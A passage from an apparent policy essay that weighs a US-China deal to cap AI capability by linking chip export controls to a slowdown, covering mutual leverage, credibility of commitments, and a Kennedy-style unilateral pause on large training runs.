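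The plan would still revive the pretext charge, and with better evidence. American officials have mostly justified the chip controls on military grounds. Under this plan they would openly restrict China in the name of AI safety, which is what Chinese critics have accused them of doing. The plan also conflicts with the advice to keep any American cap separate from the chip controls, because a bargain requires Washington to link the two.

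How much pressure Washington needs to apply depends on the terms of the deal. China has much to gain from a shared ceiling on capability, so it might agree under a modest threat or none at all. It would need much more persuading to accept a freeze at present levels, so the deals that require the most pressure are also the ones that look most like containment.

China can apply pressure too. *The Chokepoint Race* (The Wire China, 2025) reports that China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, forced Washington to delay a major expansion of export controls as part of a one-year truce. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) supports controls on the best chips but acknowledges that Beijing answered them with trade restrictions. Some American threats would also have little effect. Bessent complained in November of a "paucity of orders"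 for the H200 chip, and since China hardly buys it, Beijing is unlikely to concede much to keep access.

Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would honour the bargain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice in American technology controls between deal-making with China and strict enforcement. If Washington would ease the controls in exchange for trade concessions, Chinese negotiators may prefer to offer soybean purchases rather than a slowdown. If it is committed to strict enforcement, they may doubt that any slowdown would get the controls lifted. Congress could reduce that doubt by writing the conditions for lifting the controls into law before the talks began.

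A president could start more gently by halting all American AI training runs above a certain size for six months, with inspections, and extending the halt for as long as Chinese companies stayed below that size. President Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. He gave up little, because the United States had finished a large series of tests the year before, but he threatened nobody, and the test ban treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain followed eight weeks later.
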